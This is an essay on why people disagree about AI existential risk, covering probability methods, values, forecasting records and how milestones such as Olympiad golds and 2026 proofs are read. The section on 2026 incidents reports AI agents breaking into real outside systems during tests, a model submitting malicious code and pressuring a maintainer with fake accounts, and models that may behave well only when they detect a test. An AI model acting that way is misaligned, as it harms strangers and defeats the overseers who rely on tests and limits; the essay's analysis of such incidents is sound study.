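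Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he gives the example of a die with three of its six sides hidden. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank. Going by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two is due to ignorance, and it would disappear if someone turned the die over.

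An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The implied probability of catastrophe is the share for it divided by the combined shares for and against. Lohn shows that two people could assign the same share to evidence for catastrophe and still arrive at the estimates that the median skeptic and the median concerned participant gave at the start of the 2023 study.

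| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These two would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much they do not know. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility. He infers from the real groups' arguments that they probably also differed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them.

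Lohn's numbers are as hard to check as ordinary probabilities, and he admits that different ways of combining experts' answers can give very different results. Suppose two experts claim no ignorance and put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4%, and another gives 32%. Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

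Policymakers have to weigh the odds somehow, because doing nothing is also a decision. Suppose a £1 ticket pays £4 if the half-hidden die shows a star. The ticket is worth 67p on average if the chance is 1/6, and £2.67 if it is 4/6. Anyone who buys it purely for the money is betting that the chance is above one in four. A government that leaves AI alone because nobody knows the odds is betting that the danger is too small to justify acting. But if estimates are unreliable, opponents of regulation cannot be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good either. One sensible policy is to pay for more evidence before deciding, as a bettor might pay to see another side of the die.

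Rough odds may be enough for many decisions, but a government needs some view on whether a risk is closer to one in a hundred or one in a billion. One skeptic in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Even a 1% chance amounts to about 50 million deaths on average. At one in a billion, which was Claire's estimate for existential catastrophe, the average is about five deaths.

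### Do the two sides want different things?

People might also disagree about AI because they care about different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such differences in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. The episodes are long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, merged the results. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. A comparison of optimistic conclusions about existential risk with other speakers' pessimistic ones produced 7,526 contradictory pairs. For each pair, the models looked for "root" disagreements, those that did not simply follow from another.

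| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually, with good systems blocking bad ones, while Yampolskiy argued that an existential failure leaves no second chance. The rest of the dispute between the two sides was about definitions.

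The method can detect disputes about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, told Fridman that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not deny this in his interview, but he thought human companionship was better. Values accounted for about a third of the disagreements over AI and human relationships, though the sample was small.

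The results describe the guests of one podcast, and the 7,526 pairs come from only 193 conclusions. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the 2023 study also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts. That support is weaker than it seems, because the study's organisers defined the catastrophe in advance and asked how likely it was, which left little room to disagree about whether it would be bad. Counting disagreements also does not measure their importance, since one about values could matter more than several about causes.

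Hanson's values differ from those of many people who fear AI. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that people should free their artificial descendants to choose what they become. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, he defended a future run by emulations. He wrote that another person's "horror" at it would make sense only to people who shared that person's "strange conviction" about which creatures are special. Others would call it an existential catastrophe if machines replaced humanity, however well the machines were doing.

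*Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* sets out Hanson's reasoning. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to commit murder, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to pursue worthless goals. Hanson denies both. He thinks AIs will resemble us more than pessimists believe, and our human descendants less. He concludes that the extra fear is a bias in favour of one's own group. His premises are forecasts, so evidence could count against them. But someone could accept both and conclude that the distant future looks bad with or without AI.

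Yudkowsky is not attached to human bodies either. He wrote in 2008 that "squishy things running around on two legs" were not the height of existence. He feared that an AI whose goals nobody had carefully chosen would turn the galaxies into something worthless, such as paperclips. He and Hanson therefore disagree partly about what AIs will be like, and partly about how much of what people value now has to survive.

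Differences in values can change a person's p(doom) without any difference in forecasts. Suppose two people both see a 30% chance that AIs will peacefully replace humans as the main decision-makers, and a separate 1% chance that AI will kill everyone. A person who regards peaceful replacement as a catastrophe will report 31%, and one who does not will report 1%. Some participants in the 2023 study did not think it would necessarily be bad for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future.

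People can also agree on the risks but disagree about which are worth taking. Hanson regrets that fear has held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and thinks a better world would have been worth a few more accidents. Someone with the same forecasts but less tolerance for accidents would want stricter rules for AI.

### Who changes their mind?

If the dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, good arguments should be able to change some people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a test of this at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

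Eighty-nine people completed the same survey before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but 54 people gave the same answer both times. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
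|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event, so greater prior worry does not explain why the experts' estimates did not change. The experts may have weighed the arguments long before. Newcomers may have been persuaded because the case is sound, or because they did not yet know the best replies. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

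The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate was already around 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. The fall among experts comes from only two people. The study also had no comparison group. If an optimist gave a talk to a similar audience and the newcomers moved just as far in the other direction, their openness would be little evidence of which side has the better arguments.

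## Why does each side see the same AI milestone as support for its view?

New AI results, like talks, often fail to change the minds of people who already know the arguments. After most milestones, people on both sides say the result supports their view. Sometimes one side is fooling itself, but often both are reasoning correctly, because they already disagreed about what such a result would mean.

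### How one proof can divide two readers

Two hypothetical readers each give a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the view that intelligence is general. An AI model then proves a famous conjecture. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the proof was if the view is true than if it is false. The first reader thinks the proof was three times as likely if intelligence is general, so her odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. The second thinks it was only 1.2 times as likely, because computers can check proofs and a company could therefore train a model to find them whether or not intelligence is general. His odds become 1.2 to 9, or about a 12% chance.

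The two readers began in agreement, saw the same event and moved in the same direction, yet they are now 13 points apart without either having made a mistake.

Each ratio comes from two probabilities, and those have further consequences. The table gives one invented set for each reader.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the proof if intelligence is general | 30% | 60% |
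| Chance of the proof if it is not | 10% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.2 |
| Overall chance of the proof, before the event | 12% | 51% |
| Belief that intelligence is general, after a proof | 25% | 12% |
| The same belief, if no proof comes | 8% | 8% |

The second reader can dismiss the proof as unsurprising only if he had thought it about as likely as not. If he was saying a week earlier that it was decades away, he made up that interpretation afterwards. He could still defend a ratio of 1.2 with chances of 6% and 5%, but then he is admitting that the proof astonished him, and he needs some other reason to think it has little to do with general intelligence.

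The last row is also a commitment, because anyone who would count a proof as support for a view must count its absence as at least weak evidence against that view.

A simple test of any interpretation of a milestone is whether someone stated beforehand how likely the milestone was. Few people publish such numbers, but it also helps if they said whether a result would support or weaken their view, and roughly by how much.

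### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Yudkowsky (2016) interpreted the games in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, written after the second one. He focused on how human players had thought the games were close until AlphaGo won. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that how it lost had at least partly invalidated what he had written.

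Judging a milestone from memory can be as unreliable as judging it in haste. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. On the eve of the match, the forecasts on two public sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, were about 65%. Unless he had another forecast in mind, he remembered the result as more surprising than it was.

AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play without any human games, followed in October 2017. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky called it evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge and specialised parts from many firms were supposed to prevent any one system from getting far ahead of the others. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, a single laboratory had built it, and its design was simpler than that of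 the earlier versions. In about two years, Go programs had gone from having no serious chance against a professional to playing far better than any human, without needing to improve themselves. Yudkowsky had said that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought the program had proved him right.

Hanson answered that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition, but doubted it was anywhere near the last tool AI would need. In 2008 he had asked whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy, and he thought a program for a board game provided little evidence about that. In *How Different AGI Software*, he had responded similarly to earlier progress in Go, though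 he accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes make one large advance.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had given a probability beforehand. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that a bet against such rapid gains would have lost him money. That does not make his argument worthless, because a result that is unlikely under both theories can still favour the one under which it was more likely. If AlphaGo Zero had a 10% chance under his view and a 2% chance under Hanson's, for example, the likelihood ratio would be five to one in his favour. But Yudkowsky himself inferred what Hanson's view implied about Go, and Hanson rejected the inference. In the dispute over AI, each side often estimates both probabilities, including the one for its opponent's theory.

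Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise against itself indefinitely. He asked anyone who relied on this reply to write down the assumption that the real world is much harder to learn from, and to watch for signs that it was wrong. Hanson wrote that the best evidence on whether broad ability needs complexity is how complex the broadest systems turn out to be. In 2017 the human brain was the only good example.

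### Language models

Large language models soon provided another example, and it has not settled the matter.

Yudkowsky stresses how simple language models are. The program that defines one is short, yet a single network can do many kinds of work. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, he wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems". He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

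Yudkowsky was admitting a mistake as well as claiming credit. He said that deep learning had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. He had thought that rapid gains would probably need self-improvement or some similar trick, but they came from larger networks and more computing power. He concluded that if scaling alone can carry AI to around the human level or a little beyond, the world might stay there for a while before any foom begins, which weakens part of his old case.

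A defender of Hanson can point to the trained model that the short program produces. It contains billions of numbers learned from an enormous share of everything people have written, and in the terms of the 2008 debate, those numbers count as content. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but a language model could not learn to write without human text. Sam Altman has also described the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a large number of small improvements, which is how Hanson expected progress to come.

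Hanson's criterion gives different answers for a language model's code, which is simple, and its learned numbers, which are complex. He did not say in 2017 which he meant, so each side can now choose, in good faith, the one that supports its view. Language models are therefore weaker evidence than either side tends to suppose.

Models that learn mainly by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, would provide more informative evidence. If such a model became good at many things it had never practised, human content would matter less than Hanson's defenders think. If it improved only at what it had practised, that would support the bundle view. Mathematics is the natural place to start, because a computer can check the work.

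### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a near-term event on which their theories gave different forecasts. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model, but these were far away or hard to turn into a bet. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

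In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote in advance that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. It might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, a ratio of 2. He expected the result to provide little evidence on some other questions, including deep facts about intelligence. Another was whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had yet invested in automated proof.

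He also worked out how much credit each outcome would give. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did. An onlooker who had trusted them equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit, because both had thought a gold unlikely. A commenter thought that doubling anyone's credit over a single question was far too much. Christiano largely agreed, since neither man had studied the question closely.

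In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved in favour of a gold. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, which he had given an AI a 4% chance of solving. He had said beforehand that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as a solution to that problem, but by less.

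Others disagreed about what the medals meant, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects many of their reactions. Noam Brown of OpenAI thought the important point was that OpenAI had used a general reasoning model rather than one built for the Olympiad. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a score depends heavily on the conditions, since students would do much better with several days for each question, or with a team leader who submitted only the best of six attempts. He declined to comment on any result whose method a company had not disclosed before the contest.

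Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a more specific reason for calm. Evan Chen, an American coach who rates Olympiad problems for difficulty, rated the five that the systems solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. Earlier AI systems had already solved problems rated 30 and 40. A system slightly better than its predecessors would therefore have scored 35 points, and so would a much better one that still could not solve the sixth problem. Epoch AI had set out before the contest what the results might reveal, so it did not invent this argument afterwards. It did credit the systems with new reliability, because each had only one chance to submit and left no gaps in its five proofs.

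Epoch AI and Christiano can both be right. Seen from 2022, a gold medal by 2025 was strong evidence. But most of that evidence had already arrived by the summer of 2025 through earlier results, including a Google system's score of 28 in 2024. People who had changed their minds as those results came in had little left to learn from the medal, while those who had ignored them had to revise their views all at once. Many still had some revising to do, because prediction market odds had still implied that a gold was unlikely that year.

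### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics then moved much faster. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

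Only a minority of these results are counterexamples, which contradicts the sceptical view that AI is mainly good at searching for them. Leech and his co-authors found that counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's release. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder put them at a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade.

Another common response was that the theorems have no practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, agreed that he knew of no direct application, but thought that anyone who keeps raising this objection misunderstands how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. Whether the theorems are useful is also a separate question from whether the ability used to prove them is general.

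The success rate matters more to that question. The model solved about 9% of the problems it received, so a believer in the bundle view could say that it had solved only those that happened to suit a machine. Yudkowsky accepted that people could reasonably suspect this of the earlier results, but he thought the Riemann hypothesis was different. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which he called it the one result that people had "named, in advance" as an early warning of dangerous AI. He expected the same methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but a plant that has reached 15% has already done most of the enrichment work, and nobody knows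 whether the same is true of AI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, interpreted the proof very differently. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. He concluded that AGI had not arrived, because an AGI would not have needed the guidance. He added that nobody had yet learned a general lesson about mathematics from the 250,000-page explanation.

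Nobody could dismiss the proof itself. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

Yudkowsky and Marcus agree more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky's claim covers only abilities that someone can definitely test, and the second of the two invented readers was unimpressed precisely because proofs are easy to check. Yudkowsky and Marcus disagree about how much other work is as easy to check as mathematics. A company can check in minutes whether a change to its software raises a benchmark score, but it may need years to find out whether a new line of research was worth pursuing.

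Yudkowsky named such a proof as a warning sign beforehand, so he did not pick it after the fact, and this counts in his favour. But naming it does not establish how strong a warning it would be. In the 2023 forecasting study, the typical participant on either side indicated in advance that such a proof would hardly change their estimate of how likely catastrophe is. This counts against anyone in the concerned group who now treats the proof as decisive, though not against Yudkowsky, who may have given it more weight all along.

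Sceptics cannot claim to have seen the proof coming. Yudkowsky noted that only a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called the announcement a huge surprise, and not just to commentators like Marcus. A sceptic can consistently call the proof astonishing and credit it mostly to a gifted human partner. That explanation will have failed if a model proves a result of the same rank from a prompt that simply asks for a proof. OpenAI's October results might already offer some evidence, but Leech and his co-authors report that the company published its prompts for only ten of them.

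Later proofs also shouldn't count as much as the first. If the first reader tripled her odds that intelligence is general after each of ten proofs, she would end up more than 99.9% sure of it. But once she knows that a model can do research mathematics, further proofs are likely whether or not intelligence is general, so each one should change her odds less.

### When AI agents broke into real systems

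The angriest disagreement was over the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) concluded that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the issues that matter. Archer and Suhendra's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) also rejected the word but still regarded the systems as a risk.

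Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, blames companies for AI incidents and argues that there is no rogue AI, only AI that somebody forgot to turn off or wasn't watching. Today's systems need people to provide electricity, hardware and constant maintenance, so people can unplug them. Gyges adds that there has been no big incident since July because companies now supervise their agents.

Jerry Kaplan, who took one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, dismisses the larger fear just as firmly. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the idea of systems coming alive, realising that people exploit them and wiping out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense". He does worry about cybersecurity and product liability, and he takes agents more seriously than chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but not bite.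 On his view, a break-in is a dangerous product fault, not a sign of an uprising. But the pessimists' argument is about a machine that pursues its task through limits that people meant it to respect, which it could do without coming alive or resenting anyone.

Anthropic's assessment, published in September, supports part of each reading. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. This fits Gyges's account of careless humans. Yet Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

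In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more troubling case. During one of its tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Both views make a break-in during a badly contained test likely, so the break-in alone is little evidence for either. The institute got more useful evidence by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attacks did not become rarer, and when the institute asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results are good evidence against the most innocent explanation, that the model attacked only because it believed nothing was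 real. They are still compatible with LeCun's view that agents do what people ask of them, but an agent that follows its task even when this harms a stranger is not reassuring.

Pessimists had not clearly predicted this kind of incident. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he mostly expected a sensible AI on its way to superintelligence to hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, though his view did not rule out an early, clumsy escape. Because that view is compatible with both open misbehaviour and a long period without it, either outcome gives it little support.

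The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. An optimist will see a fault that engineers are fixing, while a pessimist will suspect that the models behave well because they have noticed the test. Both can state their likelihoods now, before anyone measures how the newer models act when they have no reason to suspect a test. Gyges's explanation can be checked in a similar way, because a large break-in at a company that was watching its agents closely would be hard to blame on neglect.

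## Whose predictions have been better, and what does that show?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, long enough ago to check some of their predictions. In 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, searched the collected debate for predictions that later events could test. For each one, the scorer asked whether a person who had believed Hanson or one who had believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened afterward.

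### Scoring the 2008 debate

The scorer thought five topics were clear enough to judge and concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though a different weighting of the topics could make the result a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

| Question | Better prediction, as judged in 2023 | How that judgment looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) | Stronger |
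| Would brain emulations come before other AI? | Yudkowsky (no), by a little | Stronger |
| Would AI systems easily share what they know? | Hanson (yes) | Doubtful |
| Would improvements to one system spread to others? | Hanson (yes) | Right so far, but untested for AIs that improve themselves |
| Would progress depend heavily on computing power? | Hanson (yes) | Right, with some evidence the other way |

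Hanson's record on Cyc is worse than the table shows. He also predicted that AIs would be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing, and language models have proved him wrong.

Brain emulation still looks distant. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before emulation, though that AI uses the neural networks he had rejected.

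The strongest dissent in the comments was about shared knowledge. The scorer had pointed out that nearly all leading systems now use one design, the transformer, and that programmers often reuse what one network has learned in another, or average the internal numbers of two related networks to get a working combination. Commenters replied that averaging works only if the networks share a starting point and early training. Nobody can easily merge two companies' models into one that combines what each has learned. One commenter would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new systems without reusing the old ones.

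Later evidence supports the dissent on the technical question. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that training a leading system takes about three months. Developers could avoid that training time if they could copy the old model's knowledge into a new design. They do reuse models when the design stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo report, for example, that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model.

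But Yudkowsky raised the difficulty of sharing knowledge to explain why one AI would pull ahead, and so far none has. *AI 2027* put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. Rivals can stay close without exchanging knowledge if they buy similar chips and train on similar text.

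On shared improvements, the scorer argued that a better transformer would help with speech, text and images. A commenter suspected that this missed Yudkowsky's point, which was about AIs that rewrite their own code. No AI had yet improved itself that way.

The judgment on computing power is firmer. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind roughly as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The scorer dated modern AI from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a far larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in AI training runs doubled about every six months. A commenter answered that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. That may be true, but it doesn't make his forecast of what researchers would actually need any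 more accurate.

The evidence since 2025 is less one-sided. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, which they called extremely uncertain, was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one behind GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Models improved a great deal over the following year, so better methods must have contributed. But companies also kept increasing their total computing power and used more of it outside the first stage of training.

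The scorer found it too unclear who was right about how much AI needs human knowledge and whether simple designs can do many kinds of work. On human knowledge, the scorer contrasted AlphaGo Zero with programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, saying that the two video game programs needed human data to get started. This is wrong about Dota 2, which OpenAI's program learned by playing against itself, although engineers scripted some of its choices. On simple designs, Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", but the scorer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument.

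Christiano had assessed the same debate a year earlier and sided more with Yudkowsky. In comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), he credited Yudkowsky with seeing that general methods would beat engineering for each separate task. He also criticised Hanson's method of asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, which had produced a timeline of about 300 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, had estimated that her field had come 5% of the way in 20 years, a pace at which the whole distance would take 400 years. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles used in analogy research, and it solved nine.

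Christiano thought events were going against Yudkowsky on the central question, whether a small group could quickly take over the world. His reason was that AI projects already cost billions of dollars. Another commenter, habryka, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Ten months later someone counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and habryka accepted this as evidence for Christiano's side.

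Christiano and the LessWrong scorer mostly agreed on individual topics but weighted them differently, and there is no rule for deciding how much Cyc should count relative to computing power.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided some of these problems, because its 169 participants gave numerical forecasts on questions with fixed rules. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the scores. Both groups had thought the actual results on AI were unlikely.

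| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that counts one mistake several times, because anyone who underestimated language models in general was likely to be wrong about all four results.

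Unlike progress in AI, progress in green technology was slower than both groups expected, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times. The experts had also expected more progress in AI than the superforecasters had, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

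Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters still failed to beat two rules that require no expertise: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat extending the trend.

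### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

The institute hoped to learn whose long-term judgments deserve more trust, so it compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest.

This undercuts two popular arguments. Experts matched superforecasters on these questions, so the superforecasters' skill on them is not a reason to trust their low estimates of AI risk. Worried experts did better on AI benchmarks, but this doesn't support their view, because the correlation doesn't indicate that accurate forecasters in general share their worry.

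The result does not prove that forecasting skill is useless for judging long-term risk. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, and most of the participants were already good forecasters, which makes any link with skill harder to see. Suppose the true correlation between skill and views on risk is 0.3, but skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck accounts for the rest. The expected correlation between scores and views is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of about that size, so the institute could easily have missed a real link.

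*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that have minds, had a similar result. Participants who were better at predicting one another's answers held much the same views as the others. But predicting what colleagues will say is a different skill from predicting what machines will do, so this result adds little evidence about who is better at predicting AI.

Predictions about AGI itself have no track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods. The tournament's next questions close in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

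### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One-year forecasts have been more accurate about benchmarks than about AI's effects in the world. Epoch AI checked the forecasts that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad.

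| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
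| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. It started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear danger to "high", which it did.

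In a survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year's AI scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. We should expect this if the two groups disagree less about next year's scores than about what high scores mean. However, few respondents were sceptical about AI risk, so we can't use the survey to compare pessimists with optimists.

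Revenue can count for or against the same school of thought, depending on whose forecast we check. The survey's worried forecasters predicted far too little revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI would be earning at a rate of $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the real figure was about $20 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched a rate of about $100 billion, and a 2026 scorecard, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, found that actual revenue was well below that.

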